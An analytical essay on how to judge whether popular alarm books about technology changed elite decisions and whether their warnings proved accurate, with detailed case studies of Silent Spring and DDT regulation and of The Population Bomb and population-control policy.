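# Popular books on technological danger: whether they steer elite decisions, and how accurate they are

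## How to tell whether a book changed a decision and whether its warning was right

Popular books that warn of danger from technology tend to be known either for what they changed or for whether they were right. Many people credit Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), on pesticides, with American pesticide law. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) is better known for its failed forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Influence and accuracy are separate questions, because a government can act on a false forecast and an accurate one can go unread. Both questions now come up about popular books on artificial intelligence, whose readers include legislators, investors and the founders of AI laboratories.

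An *alarm book* is a book for general readers whose main purpose is to warn of a serious danger from a technology or from industrial growth. An *elite decision* is a choice by someone with unusual power over money, law or institutions, such as a president, a legislator, a large donor or a company founder. A book *steers* an elite decision if the decision would have been different had the book not appeared. Steering is hard to establish because nobody can observe the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened without the book.

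### Four grades of influence

When people call a book influential, they may mean that a president kept it by the bed or that a law would not have passed without it, so it helps to split the claim into four grades.

*Exposure* means that the decision-maker read the book. A diary entry, a letter to the author or an answer at a press conference can establish this. A memoir is weaker evidence, because its writer already knows which books became famous.

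*Citation* means that the decision-maker named the book in the official record: hearings, floor debates, committee reports or the preamble of a law. A citation can still prove very little, since politicians also quote sources to defend views they already hold. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Conceptual Use of Research Evidence May Be More Common Than You Think* describes a study of childhood obesity policy in the US Congress between 2000 and 2014 that suggests a rough test. When a speaker set out the evidence before drawing a conclusion, the researchers inferred that the evidence was informing somebody's view. When the conclusion came first, they suspected that the evidence was there to justify it. This test is easy to apply, though a good speechwriter could defeat it.

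*Adoption* means that the decision contains the book's diagnosis or its remedy. Comparing the two texts can show this if they share something that is hard to explain any other way, such as a coined phrase, an odd number or, best of all, a mistake that first appeared in the book. The overlap shows almost nothing if a government panel had proposed the same remedy two years earlier. Ideas also change as they spread. *Changing Minds*, Polletta and Amenta's study of American social movements, found that a movement's ideas may become common sense, but not always the ones it intended. It therefore helps to record separately whether a law took over the diagnosis, the remedy or an altered version of either.

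*Difference* means that the book steered the decision, which would have gone another way without it. The evidence includes when officials started drafting and whether anything else that happened between the book and the decision, such as an accident, a lawsuit or an election, could explain it. It also includes whether similar countries where few people had read the book decided the same thing.

One way to measure a book's effect on a decision is to subtract the probability of the decision without the book from its probability with it. If a law had a 90% chance of passing without the book, the book can have added at most ten percentage points, no matter how many senators held up a copy. A book might also bring an inevitable law forward by a few years or change what is in it. Those effects are real, but smaller than causing a law that would not otherwise have passed.

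The grades run from weaker to stronger claims, but a book need not meet them in order. A legislator who never opened the book may vote differently under pressure from constituents who read it, which is difference without exposure. A president may read a book, praise it in public and then sign a bill that would have been signed without it. A book can also do a lot of *agenda-setting*, which means changing which problems officials and the public attend to, without changing any decision.

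### Why difference is hard to show

Books that warn about a technology tend to appear when concern is already rising. Publishers look for subjects that worry readers, and authors react to the same accidents and scientific findings as legislators. The same events can therefore lead to both a book and a law, so a law passed after a book was not necessarily influenced by it.

People who say a book changed a decision also often have a stake in the claim, because authors, their families and publishers gain from a reputation for influence. Abraham Lincoln supposedly greeted Harriet Beecher Stowe, author of the anti-slavery novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, as the little woman who had made the Civil War. This is perhaps the most famous tribute to a book's power, but it first appeared in print in 1896, about thirty-four years after the meeting, and it came from Stowe's family. A relative who was at the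 meeting wrote that Lincoln had no idea who Stowe was.

Selection bias can also make alarm books look influential, because books that were followed by laws may be more likely to be remembered. Suppose that a hundred alarm books come out and none has any effect, but each deals with a problem on which the legislature has a one-in-ten chance of acting within a decade anyway. Laws will follow about ten of the books. If journalists and historians write about those ten while the other ninety go out of print, a law will have followed every book on a list of famous alarm books, even though none of the books caused one.

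Relying on famous books probably distorts the record on accuracy too, though the direction is less obvious. Vivid forecasts attract readers, and people remember the spectacular misses, while a sober warning that came true may be forgotten. Well-documented cases can show how a book steers a decision, but not how often alarm books succeed, even if the archival work on the famous ones is careful.

### What a book can supply, and what it can't

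Political scientists' research on how ideas get into law gives some reason to doubt claims that a book led directly to a statute. The best-known account is John Kingdon's, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes Kingdon's model as three streams that run more or less independently through a political system. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a thing the government should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists work up proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and shifts in public mood. An issue reaches the agenda when the three meet during a short "policy window". A crisis may open the window, or a *policy entrepreneur*, someone who puts time and resources into getting a change made, may help to open it.

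The writer of an alarm book fits rather well the role of "problem broker", a later addition to Kingdon's theory. *Alive and Kicking at 40* (Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, 2024) describes a problem broker as someone who frames a condition as a public problem and tries to get policymakers to accept that framing. On Kingdon's account, this is only one of the things a new law needs. A book can succeed completely as a book and still produce no law if nobody has drafted a workable proposal or the majority is hostile.

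A problem can reach the agenda without a remedy being adopted. Signé describes a two-step version of the theory, in which a first window produces a proposal and a second determines whether it passes. Vetoes and party numbers matter much more in the second. Anyone testing a book's influence therefore has to check both when officials took up the problem and when they chose the remedy, since the book may have affected only the first. Kingdon also distinguished visible participants, such as the president, leading members of Congress and the media, from a hidden group of academics, civil servants and legislative staff. According to a summary of the book by SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, the visible group affects the agenda and the hidden group affects the alternatives. A popular book mostly reaches the visible group, so its diagnosis will probably have more influence than its remedy.

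According to the same summary, Kingdon rejects the search for where an idea began, because ideas have many sources and each source has an earlier one. This is a fair objection to calling any book the origin of a law, but a weaker one to the test for difference, which doesn't require the author to have thought of anything first. An author who popularises a thirty-year-old idea at the right moment may steer a decision that the idea's inventor had no influence on.

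One weakness of Kingdon's scheme is that a researcher can use its three streams and window to plausibly explain nearly any law after the fact. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis report criticism that studies using the scheme lack rigour and fail to define or measure its main concepts consistently. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg warn against story-telling and confirmation bias, and favour hypotheses that could turn out false. For a book, that means stating beforehand what evidence would count against its influence, such as a draft bill older than the book.

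Another obstacle is that officials can rarely give concrete examples of research they have used. For *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980), the Harvard researcher Carol Weiss drew on interviews in which she and two colleagues asked 155 people in senior posts at American mental health agencies whether they consciously used research in their decisions. Only 7% could give fairly concrete examples. Another 50% described general uses, such as keeping up with the field or getting a sense of direction. A further 22% said they did not use research consciously but felt that it had entered their thinking, 10% said they used it but could not say how, and 11% said they never used it. Weiss concluded that research mostly reaches policy in "diffuse ways", as background ideas that gradually enter discussion.

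The decisions also often lacked a clear moment of choice, which makes it hard to say what a book changed. Weiss observed that policy in large organisations may build up from small steps in many offices, without any meeting where someone weighs the options and picks one. A decision made by a single donor or founder on a known date should be much easier to trace than an agency's.

A missing citation is poor evidence that a book had no influence. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Studying the Use of Research Evidence in Policy and Practice* (2015) notes that research mixes with everything else officials hear, which makes the deciding factor hard to isolate. It adds that some officials use research without knowing it, as when a school district adopts a curriculum unaware of the studies behind it.

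Weiss told a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that this slow absorption of ideas was much less common in the legislature than in the bureaucracy, according to notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*. Members of Congress read for about ten and a half minutes a day, usually press items chosen by their staff, and politicians most often used research to support a position they already had. The congressional study of obesity policy seems to show otherwise. The William T. Grant Foundation reports that of 6,684 uses of research in the study's documents, 68% informed an understanding of the issue, 13% applied a finding directly to a decision and only 12% justified an existing preference. But 73% of the uses that informed understanding were also attempts to persuade other policymakers, and the people making those attempts may well have already made up their minds. So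 the two findings conflict less than they seem to, and public documents remain a doubtful guide to what changed anyone's mind.

These findings are about research, and the percentages should not be applied to popular books. People remember a bestseller's title and author, which probably makes it more likely to be cited than a journal article. The long delays probably do apply to books. In the same talk, Weiss described DARE, a programme in which police officers taught schoolchildren to refuse drugs. Evaluations found that it did not work, yet many of the school districts in Weiss's study were only cutting it back or dropping it about eight years after the first evaluation. They did so partly because teenage drug use no longer looked like a crisis, and other causes like this accumulate over such a long delay.

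### Four parts of a warning

Whether a book's warning was right is a separate question from whether the book changed a decision. The danger named, its size, its date and the proposed remedy each need their own assessment, because an author can be right about some and wrong about others. For example, an author can identify a real poison and recommend a remedy that would have worked, but exaggerate the deaths tenfold and predict them twenty years too early.

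Before looking at the outcome, the scorer should copy the claim from the first edition, including any date or number, and decide what would count as a hit. Authors revise later editions and readers misremember the original claim, usually in ways that bring it closer to what happened. If the author wrote only that disaster would come "soon", the timing cannot be scored, and the scorer should not supply a date, whether generous or harsh.

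The next step is to separate flat forecasts, which state that something will happen, from *conditional forecasts*, which state what will happen if people follow a particular course, such as leaving a chemical unregulated. A conditional forecast can be tested only if people follow that course. If they don't, it should be recorded as "no score". It is a mistake to count an untested forecast as right, as authors sometimes do, or as wrong, as critics sometimes do. The condition must appear in the original text, so an "unless we act" added in a later interview doesn't count.

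A *self-defeating forecast* is one that fails because people acted on it. Econlib traces the idea to the sociologist Robert Merton and illustrates it with warnings of mass starvation, which by its account helped spur the advances in farming that made starvation unlikely. The idea is sound, but it is also a convenient defence for anyone whose forecast has failed. An author who uses it needs evidence that the danger was real on the old course, that people changed course, and that they did so because of the warning. The third point is a claim of difference, the highest grade of influence, and needs the same evidence as any other such claim.

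Some claims can't be scored yet because their date has not arrived. The record should list them as open and include what evidence would settle them, so that nobody drops them or counts them early.

### An invented example

Suppose that in March 1985 an engineer publishes *Bad Air*, a book warning that a new type of gas heater leaks deadly fumes into homes. The engineer forecasts that a leak will kill at least ten people in one building before the end of 1986. The engineer also forecasts that the heaters will kill 1,000 people in 1987 and 5,000 in 1995 if the government leaves them unregulated, and proposes a ban. In January 1987 a leak kills nineteen people in an apartment block, and in 1988 parliament passes a law that allows the heaters but requires alarms and licensed installers.

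The health minister's diary for June 1985 mentions finishing the book, which establishes exposure, and the minister cited it by name at the press conference for the bill. The official memorandum on the bill repeats the engineer's figure that one heater in forty leaks. The true figure was one in four hundred, and the error began with an arithmetic slip in the book, so its repetition is good evidence that the government adopted the book's diagnosis. The remedy, alarms and licences, came from the fire service, which had recommended them in 1983.

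The evidence that the book made a difference is weaker. The ministry began drafting the law in February 1987, twenty months after the minister read the book and a few weeks after the accident. A neighbouring country, where nobody had published *Bad Air*, passed almost the same law in 1989. The accident explains the law better than the book does. The book may have brought the law forward by a year, but that is a guess from a single comparison.

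The warning scores as follows.

| Part | What the engineer wrote | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | The heaters leak deadly fumes | Coroners confirmed it | Right |
| Size, 1987 | 1,000 deaths if unregulated | 90 deaths, before any regulation | Wrong, about eleven times too high |
| Size, 1995 | 5,000 deaths if unregulated | 12 deaths, after regulation | No score: the condition lapsed |
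| Date | Ten or more deaths in one building by the end of 1986 | Nineteen deaths in January 1987 | Wrong, by a month |
| Remedy | A ban | Nobody tried one | No score |

The engineer's prediction counts as "wrong" because it missed its deadline by a month. A scorer who extends one deadline after seeing the result will find reasons to extend others. A reader may still reasonably think better of the engineer for coming so close.

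The engineer could credit the book with preventing the 5,000 deaths only if the law had depended on it, which the documents don't support. The figure for 1987 also counts against this explanation, because the engineer's number was already far too high while the heaters were still unregulated, as the forecast assumed.

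## Following the documents from book to law: Silent Spring and pesticides

*Silent Spring* is a good first case because documents survive for nearly every step from the book to the American ban on DDT ten years later, the decision people most often credit to it. DDT was a cheap insecticide that stayed active for years. Armies used it against typhus and malaria during the Second World War, and afterwards American farmers, foresters and town councils sprayed it widely. Rachel Carson, a former government biologist who had written three bestsellers about the sea, argued that DDT and related chemicals were killing birds and fish, building up in food chains and human fat, and breeding resistant insects. She objected to indiscriminate use by people who knew little about the harm, but did not ask for an end to all insecticides.

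The table gives the highest grade of influence that the documents support at each link.

| Date | Link | Highest grade supported |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 1962 | *The New Yorker* prints excerpts | Citation |
| 29 August 1962 | President Kennedy's press conference | Citation |
| May 1963 | Science advisers' report | Adoption of the diagnosis, and probably difference to the timing |
| May and June 1963 | Senate hearings | Probably difference to the timing |
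| 1964 | Change to pesticide law | Probably difference to the timing, but the remedy came from elsewhere |
| December 1970 | Environmental Protection Agency opens | Agenda-setting only |
| June 1972 | The agency cancels DDT for crops | Adoption of the diagnosis |

### From the magazine to the first law, 1962 to 1964

*The New Yorker* printed the first of three excerpts from *Silent Spring* on 16 June 1962. *Rhetoric and Response* (Mart, 2010) recounts that by mid-August, six weeks before the book went on sale, three representatives and a senator had read parts of the articles into the Congressional Record.

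On 29 August a reporter asked Kennedy whether he had considered having the Department of Agriculture or the Public Health Service look more closely at DDT. Kennedy replied, "Yes, and I know that they already are", followed by "I think particularly, of course, since Miss Carson's book" (transcript of Kennedy's news conference, 1962). He clearly cites the book, but anyone in Washington that summer could have named it without reading it. Stoll (2012), in *Rachel Carson's Silent Spring, a Book that Changed the World*, writes that the excerpts disturbed Kennedy and that he asked his science advisers to investigate, which may well be true, but the transcript doesn't show it. Kennedy's answer also implies that officials had begun looking at pesticides before the book, or at least without an order from him.

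On 15 May 1963, Kennedy released *Use of Pesticides*, a report by the President's Science Advisory Committee, with a statement that he had already asked agencies to carry out its recommendations and to draft legislation. The panel named *Silent Spring* in its final recommendation, on public education, and said that people had generally been unaware of the toxicity of pesticides until the book came out. This is good evidence of agenda-setting, because informed people wrote it within a year of the book's publication.

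The panel also agreed with much of Carson's diagnosis. It described pesticides accumulating up food chains, found the evidence behind some safety limits inadequate, and wanted the government to work towards eliminating persistent toxic pesticides. But it put far more weight than Carson had on the benefits to farming and health. The overlap is weak evidence that the panel took the diagnosis from the book, because entomologists had published most of it years earlier and the panel could have drawn on their work instead. Anelli, Krupke and Prasad (2006), in *Professional Entomology and the 44 Noisy Years since Silent Spring*, found that a 1947 report by a committee of American entomologists anticipated four of Carson's main concerns, including harm to other wildlife and worse pest outbreaks after spraying killed the pests' natural enemies. It is easier to defend the claim that the book affected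 whether and when the panel sat, since according to Mart almost every newspaper article on the report named Carson as the reason for it.

The television network CBS broadcast a documentary about the book on 3 April 1963, to an audience of 10 to 15 million. The next day Senator Abraham Ribicoff announced hearings on pollution that would cover pesticides. The timing suggests that Ribicoff wanted to use the publicity, but it doesn't prove that the broadcast caused the hearings, since his staff would have needed more than a day to plan them. When Carson testified on 4 June, by Stoll's account, Ribicoff greeted her with "You are the lady who started all this". The greeting, which echoes Lincoln's supposed words to Harriet Beecher Stowe, was a politician's courtesy to a star witness, so it is weak evidence that Carson was the cause.

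The law that followed was narrow. Until then, if the Department of Agriculture refused to register a pesticide, the manufacturer could demand registration "under protest" and sell it anyway, with no notice of the refusal on the label. Congress ended this in 1964 (Mart dates the change to 1963) and required registration numbers on labels. Only seven products were on sale under protest at the time. The President's Science Advisory Committee had recommended both changes, but it noted that the Department of Agriculture already favoured the label numbers and regarded protest registrations as an evasion of the law. Carson's two main requests to the Senate were strict control of aerial spraying and the eventual elimination of persistent pesticides, and the 1964 law did neither. As Kingdon's account would predict, her description of the problem had more influence than her proposed solutions.

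The book probably led Congress to pass this law sooner. The loophole was old and the department disliked it, but Congress closed it only after a year of hearings at which Carson was the best-known witness.

### Where the trail thins, 1964 to 1972

After 1964, other people's work increasingly came between the book and the decisions. Three more expert panels, one in 1965 and two in 1969, recommended phasing out DDT. The Department of Agriculture cancelled some uses between 1967 and 1970, including those on house flies and many food crops. Yet the historian Thomas Dunlap, whom Mart quotes, concluded that neither the book nor the controversy significantly changed how Americans used or regulated pesticides. Pesticide sales rose by more than 16% in 1962, the year the book was published, and were still rising the following spring.

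The Environmental Defense Fund, a group of scientists and lawyers that grew out of a local fight over DDT spraying on Long Island, began taking the issue to court in 1967. The Nixon administration set up the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970, after an oil spill off Santa Barbara, a fire on a polluted river in Cleveland and the first Earth Day, and made it responsible for regulating pesticides. An official history of the agency, quoted in UNH Extension's *Silent Spring*, credits Carson with a public outcry for government action, but that history appeared thirty years after the book and has the same weakness as a memoir. The book plausibly helped to create the public that turned out for Earth Day, but that would show only that it helped set the agenda. The effect of the spill and the fire can be explained without the book.

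The new agency issued notices to cancel all remaining uses of DDT in January 1971, but only because a court ordered it to after a suit by the Environmental Defense Fund, according to the EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975). Two months later it refused to suspend sales while the cancellations were being decided. Manufacturers demanded a hearing, which lasted seven months and produced 9,312 pages of transcript from 125 expert witnesses. The hearing examiner then recommended withdrawing all the cancellations. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the agency, reviewed the case personally and overruled the examiner on 14 June 1972, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974).

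Ruckelshaus's reasons included DDT's persistence, movement through the environment and build-up in food chains, all of which appear in *Silent Spring*. By then they also appeared in thousands of pages of testimony, much of it about research that came after the book. If Ruckelshaus had agreed with the examiner, most DDT registrations would have survived, at least for a while. The cancellation depended on a lawsuit, a court order and one official's judgement, all of which the book could have affected only indirectly.

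### Rival causes

American use of DDT peaked in 1959, three years before *Silent Spring* was published, which weakens the claim that the book ended its use. Use fell from nearly 80 million pounds that year to about 12 million in the early 1970s, a drop of 85% before the ban took effect. The EPA attributed the decline to insect resistance, better alternatives, public concern and added government restrictions. The book could have affected only the last two. The Department of Agriculture had also begun to cut its own spraying in 1958, and the area it treated with DDT fell from 4.9 million acres in 1957 to just over 100,000 in 1967.

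Public alarm predates the book too. In 1957 the department began spraying large areas against the gypsy moth and the fire ant, and farmers and conservationists protested when fish and birds died. Long Island residents sued to stop the gypsy moth spraying and lost. Just before Thanksgiving 1959, the government announced that some of the cranberry crop was contaminated with a weedkiller that caused cancer in rats, and sales collapsed. Solecki and Shelley (1996) use Kingdon's model in *Pollution, Political Agendas, and Policy Windows* to argue that pollution had become a significant national issue by the late 1950s.

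The thalidomide scandal broke in July 1962, between the first excerpt from Silent Spring and the book's publication. The sedative had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies abroad, and a single reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market. Kennedy (1962) opened his press conference of 1 August with thalidomide, four weeks before a reporter asked him about DDT. A reporter who had just covered one chemical that experts wrongly thought safe had an obvious reason to ask about another.

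The book's effect is hard to separate from these other causes because Carson used several of them. The Long Island plaintiffs gave her their evidence, she wrote about the cranberries, and she compared pesticides with radioactive fallout, which already frightened her readers. The scares probably made the book more effective, and the book connected them into one argument. Scientists had published warnings about DDT since 1945, and magazines had carried critical articles, but neither drew anything like the response of 1962, which suggests that the book had an effect of its own.

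Stoll found that *Silent Spring* was powerful in the United States and Sweden but much less influential elsewhere in Europe. Hungary still banned DDT in 1968, and West Germany did in 1972, which suggests that the United States would probably have restricted DDT during the 1970s without the book. The comparison is rough, though, because European regulators read American research, some of which the book may have encouraged.

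### How accurate the warning was

Carson was right that DDT and similar insecticides were killing birds. The President's Science Advisory Committee found that nearly 80% of birds died in some heavily sprayed areas. It also described how robins died in Wisconsin and Michigan after trees were sprayed against Dutch elm disease. Earthworms ate the fallen leaves and stored the DDT, and the robins ate the worms. At Clear Lake in California, the water contained 0.02 parts per million of a related insecticide, TDE, but the plankton contained 5 parts per million and the fat of the fish contained hundreds to thousands. Grebes that ate the fish died.

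Carson wrote that the robin, like the bald eagle, seemed to be on the verge of extinction. She was wrong about the robin, which vanished from some sprayed towns but remained one of the most common birds in North America. She was much closer to the truth about the eagle. In 1963, surveyors counted only about 400 nesting pairs in the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii. The Fish and Wildlife Service estimated more than 71,000 by 2019, although protecting the birds from shooting and protecting their nesting sites also helped them recover.

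Carson reported that eagles were failing to raise young and correctly suspected insecticides, but she did not know the mechanism. In 1967 the British ornithologist Derek Ratcliffe showed that the eggshells of peregrine falcons and sparrowhawks had become abruptly thinner from the late 1940s, when DDT came into use. Feeding experiments then confirmed that DDE, which forms when DDT breaks down, thins the shells of some species. Birds of prey and pelicans are very sensitive to it, while chickens are barely affected. The effect can last for decades. According to a CBS report that Stoll quotes, bald eagle eggs left in wild nests on Catalina Island, off California, hatched unaided in 2007 for the first time in decades.

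Her warning about resistance was also right, though she was reporting it more than predicting it. By 1963, more than 100 pests had already developed resistance to at least one chemical. More than 600 species of insects and mites now have, and resistance to several classes of insecticide is common among the mosquitoes that spread malaria in Africa.

The evidence on cancer was weaker then and still is. In a 1959 letter to her editor, which Anelli and colleagues quote, Carson admitted that nobody could yet honestly say what a lifetime's exposure would do to people. In the book she argued that no level of exposure to a cancer-causing chemical was safe. The science advisers reported that dieldrin and aldrin, two related insecticides, had quadrupled liver tumours in mice, but that DDT had produced none in one long feeding experiment on rats. A few volunteers had swallowed up to 35 milligrams of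 DDT a day without apparent harm, but they were observed for only eighteen months, too short a time to reveal much about cancer.

In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified DDT as "probably carcinogenic to humans", based on sufficient evidence in animals but only limited evidence in people. Barbara Cohn and colleagues, using blood that Californian women had given in the 1960s, linked high exposure before the age of fourteen to a much greater risk of breast cancer by fifty. Most studies that measured DDT in women's blood later in life found no such link, perhaps because they didn't measure exposure at the age when it matters. Carson didn't estimate how many cancers DDT would cause, so there is no figure to score for accuracy. Current evidence leans toward her warning that DDT can cause cancer, but doesn't settle the question.

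*Silent Spring* opens with an imaginary town where the birds have fallen silent. Carson did not say when real towns would look like it, so the timing of her warning cannot be scored either.

Carson preferred biological controls, though nobody has tried them on the scale she wanted. One such method, releasing sterile males so that the next generation of pests never hatches, later cleared the screwworm, a livestock parasite, from the whole United States. But farmers mostly replaced DDT with other chemicals, some so much more poisonous to handle that the government had to run a training programme, Project Safeguard, to teach farmers to use them. American farm use of pesticides had doubled by 1994.

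The forecasts made by the book's opponents should be checked too. Robert White-Stevens, a chemical company scientist, told CBS viewers that following Carson's teachings would return humanity to the Dark Ages. He may have meant giving up all pesticides, which Carson had not proposed and no country tried. If he meant giving up DDT on crops, the United States did so after 1972 and its harvests did not collapse.

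### The charge that the book cost lives

The most serious accusation against *Silent Spring* is that it led to deaths by ending the use of DDT against malaria. In 1971 Thomas Jukes, a chemist who had worked for the pesticide manufacturer American Cyanamid, argued that an American ban would create a worldwide prejudice against DDT, wreck the campaign against malaria and cause deaths. A character in Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear* (2004) says that banning DDT killed more people than Hitler. Free-market think tanks spread similar claims around the centenary of Carson's birth in 2007.

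Anelli and colleagues report that DDT helped cut malaria cases in Sri Lanka from 3 million in 1946 to 29 in 1964. If a book had stopped campaigns like that one, it could have caused an enormous number of deaths.

The American order did not stop them, because it left public health uses alone and placed no restriction on exports, according to the EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972). The science advisers had also exempted the control of disease-carrying insects from the restrictions they recommended in 1963. Foreign buyers took 67% of American DDT production in 1969, up from 12% in 1950, so exports for malaria control grew through the years when the book was most famous. They then halved between 1970 and 1972. This fall began before the ban took effect, and malaria programmes already had other reasons to cut back, though a critic could see it as the start of the prejudice that Jukes predicted.

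One reason malaria control faltered was that mosquitoes became resistant to DDT, partly because crops had been sprayed so heavily. Another was that spraying sometimes stopped too early. Sri Lanka stopped in 1964 because it had almost no malaria left, and an epidemic followed in 1968 and 1969. The country went back to DDT, then changed to another insecticide in the 1970s as its mosquitoes became resistant. The World Health Organization had given up its goal of early worldwide eradication in 1969, three years before the American order on DDT. Carson had warned in Silent Spring that resistance would undermine disease control, and restricting DDT on farms may have kept it useful against mosquitoes for longer.

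The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants that took effect in 2004, restricts DDT but lets countries make and spray it against disease-carrying insects, including the mosquitoes that spread malaria, where they lack a safe, effective and affordable alternative. In 2006, the World Health Organization publicly backed spraying DDT inside homes, and India kept using it on a large scale.

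A narrower version of the charge is harder to dismiss, because hostility to DDT probably led to deaths in South Africa. The country replaced DDT with pyrethroids, a different class of insecticide, in 1996, partly for environmental reasons. A mosquito species resistant to pyrethroids returned, and malaria cases more than doubled by 2000. The government brought DDT back that year and cases fell sharply, although it also introduced a better drug at about the same time. To blame *Silent Spring*, a critic would have to show that the book influenced a South African decision thirty-four years later, an even longer chain of influence than the one from the book to Ruckelshaus.

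## Checking what came first: The Population Bomb and population control

A book can't have caused a decision made before it came out. This rules out several claims about *The Population Bomb* (1968), in which the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich warned that population growth was about to cause mass famine. Ehrlich drafted the book in about three weeks with his wife, Anne, whose name the publisher left off the cover. Admirers and critics have credited it with American aid for family planning abroad, the campaign group Zero Population Growth, President Nixon's 1969 message to Congress on population, the federal family planning law of 1970 and India's sterilisation drive of 1975 to 1977. Some critics add China's one-child policy.

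Almost nobody noticed *The Population Bomb* when it came out in May 1968, so even its publication date is too generous a starting point for its influence. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, no major newspaper reviewed it for four months, and *The New York Times* gave it a single paragraph almost a year later. It became a bestseller only after Ehrlich appeared on NBC's *Tonight Show* in February 1970. An official could have read it before then, but any claim that it worked through mass readership and public pressure has to rest on decisions made after that broadcast.

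### Two decades of earlier warnings

Ehrlich's argument was at least twenty years old when he published *The Population Bomb*. In 1948 William Vogt published *Road to Survival* and Fairfield Osborn published *Our Plundered Planet*. Both books warned that growing human numbers were exhausting the land. Ehrlich read Vogt as a student, so there is better evidence that Vogt's book influenced Ehrlich than that Ehrlich's book influenced most of the officials discussed here. The geographer Pierre Desrochers describes *The Population Bomb* as the latest in a long line of such books, reports and pamphlets. Hugh Moore, who had made a fortune from Dixie paper cups and feared that overpopulation would spread communism, had already used the title for a pamphlet in 1954, and Ehrlich's publisher asked him for permission to reuse it.

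The organisations that promoted population control also existed by then. *Reconceiving International History* (Manela, 2009) reviews Matthew Connelly's *Fatal Misconception* (2008), the standard critical history of the movement. Connelly traces the movement's founding to a private conference that John D. Rockefeller III called in Williamsburg, Virginia, in 1952. The conference led to the Population Council, which paid to train demographers around the world. The International Planned Parenthood Federation opened in London the same year.

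The American government took longer to get involved. In 1959 a committee on military aid under William Draper, a retired general, recommended that the United States help countries that wanted to slow their population growth. President Eisenhower worried about the subject in private but would not take it up in public, partly because he feared how Catholic voters would react. Congress then authorised research on family planning under the foreign aid law of 1961, according to USAID (2022), the American aid agency.

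Lyndon Johnson went much further. Draper and other campaigners lobbied him after the 1964 election, and USAID started its first population programme in 1965, according to PAI's *50 Years of U.S. International Family Planning Assistance*. (Draper co-founded PAI, so it has some interest in the story.) USAID had provided about $10.5 million by 1967. That April, nineteen senators backed an amendment that would have authorised $50 million a year for three years, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Congress settled on $35 million for the 1968 fiscal year and added a section on population growth to the permanent foreign aid law, according to PAI's *Once Upon a Time*. So before *The Population Bomb* was written, Congress had set aside more than three times as much for one year as USAID had provided in total.

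Johnson also used food aid as leverage. From 1965 he released American grain to India in small instalments, and in 1966 he held back wheat until India promised a more vigorous family planning programme. A second alarm book, *Famine 1975!* (1967), by the brothers William and Paul Paddock, proposed treating hungry countries as army surgeons treat the wounded, giving food to those that might recover and none to those that "can't be saved". It put India and Egypt in the second group. Ehrlich praised the scheme and wanted the United States to adopt some form of it. The Paddocks' ideas found an audience in Washington, but Johnson had been rationing India's wheat for more than a year before their book was published.

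### Decisions the book could have affected

Zero Population Growth, now called Population Connection, has the best claim to being a result of the book. Ehrlich founded it in 1968 with Richard Bowers and Charles Remington, according to *Population Connection's statement on Paul Ehrlich's passing* (Nater, 2026). He might have started a campaign without writing a book, but the group seems unlikely to have grown as it did without the bestseller and the television appearances. The group's own effect is less clear. American fertility had already fallen below replacement level by 1972, and the group turned to restricting immigration, according to the Manchester Times article *The long shadow of Paul Ehrlich's 'Population Bomb'*.

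Nixon's message is a much weaker case. He sent it on 18 July 1969, seven months before the *Tonight Show* broadcast. The agenda for a White House meeting three days earlier set aside half an hour for the "Population Crisis Message" (*Republican Leadership Meeting*, 1969, Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library), so the White House was already using the language of crisis while the book was still obscure. *Little Known Presidential Population Leadership*, a page by the campaign group Negative Population Growth, credits Nixon's aide Daniel Patrick Moynihan with persuading him, although the group might have been glad to credit Ehrlich. Moynihan or someone on his staff could have read the book early, so a White House memo quoting it would change this assessment.

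The message sounds like Ehrlich when it calls population growth one of the most "serious challenges to human destiny" of the late twentieth century, but Nixon's requests do not. He wanted a commission to study the subject, and family planning services within five years for every woman who wanted them and couldn't afford them. Time magazine reported that this would add $150 million to the $64 million a year the government then spent on birth control. Ehrlich wanted higher taxes on larger families, luxury taxes on goods for children, and a federal department with power to do whatever it took to reach a "reasonable" population size.

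The book was already famous when Congress passed the family planning law in December 1970, so it could have influenced the law. But the law's main remedy, subsidised and voluntary contraception, came from Nixon's message and older programmes. Congress had already extended family planning under two anti-poverty laws in 1967, according to EBSCO's *Family Planning Services and Population Research Act Extends Reproductive Rights*. The book may have won the bill some votes or sped its passage, and it surely raised public interest in family planning. However, The Conversation's *A long fuse* notes that millions of Americans already shared Ehrlich's fears in 1968, and that feminists had their own reasons for supporting contraception.

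### India's sterilisation drive

The most serious charge against the book is that it led to forced sterilisation. During India's Emergency of 1975 to 1977, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties, her son Sanjay, who held no office, led a campaign of sterilisation and slum clearance. Many states required people to be sterilised to get water, ration cards, medical care or a pay rise. Smithsonian magazine puts the number sterilised in a single year at more than eight million. It also says that Ehrlich's statements contributed to alarm that led to abuses in many countries. The geographer Danny Dorling, in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, likewise writes that Ehrlich's emphasis on population influenced oppressive policies.

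Yet India's family planning programme began in 1952, sixteen years before the book, as part of the country's first five-year plan. Mobile camps sterilised 158,000 people in 1962. In 1971 an official in the state of Gujarat boasted of a world record of 223,060 sterilisations in sixty days. This alarmed the International Planned Parenthood Federation enough that it advised ending support for the programme, so foreigners were then trying to restrain Indian officials. Manela mainly criticises Connelly for making it too easy to forget that national leaders had their own aims. They took foreign money and advice, but they wanted to shape their own nations. India's campaign became most violent just after the international movement had suffered its worst defeat, at a United Nations conference in Bucharest in 1974.

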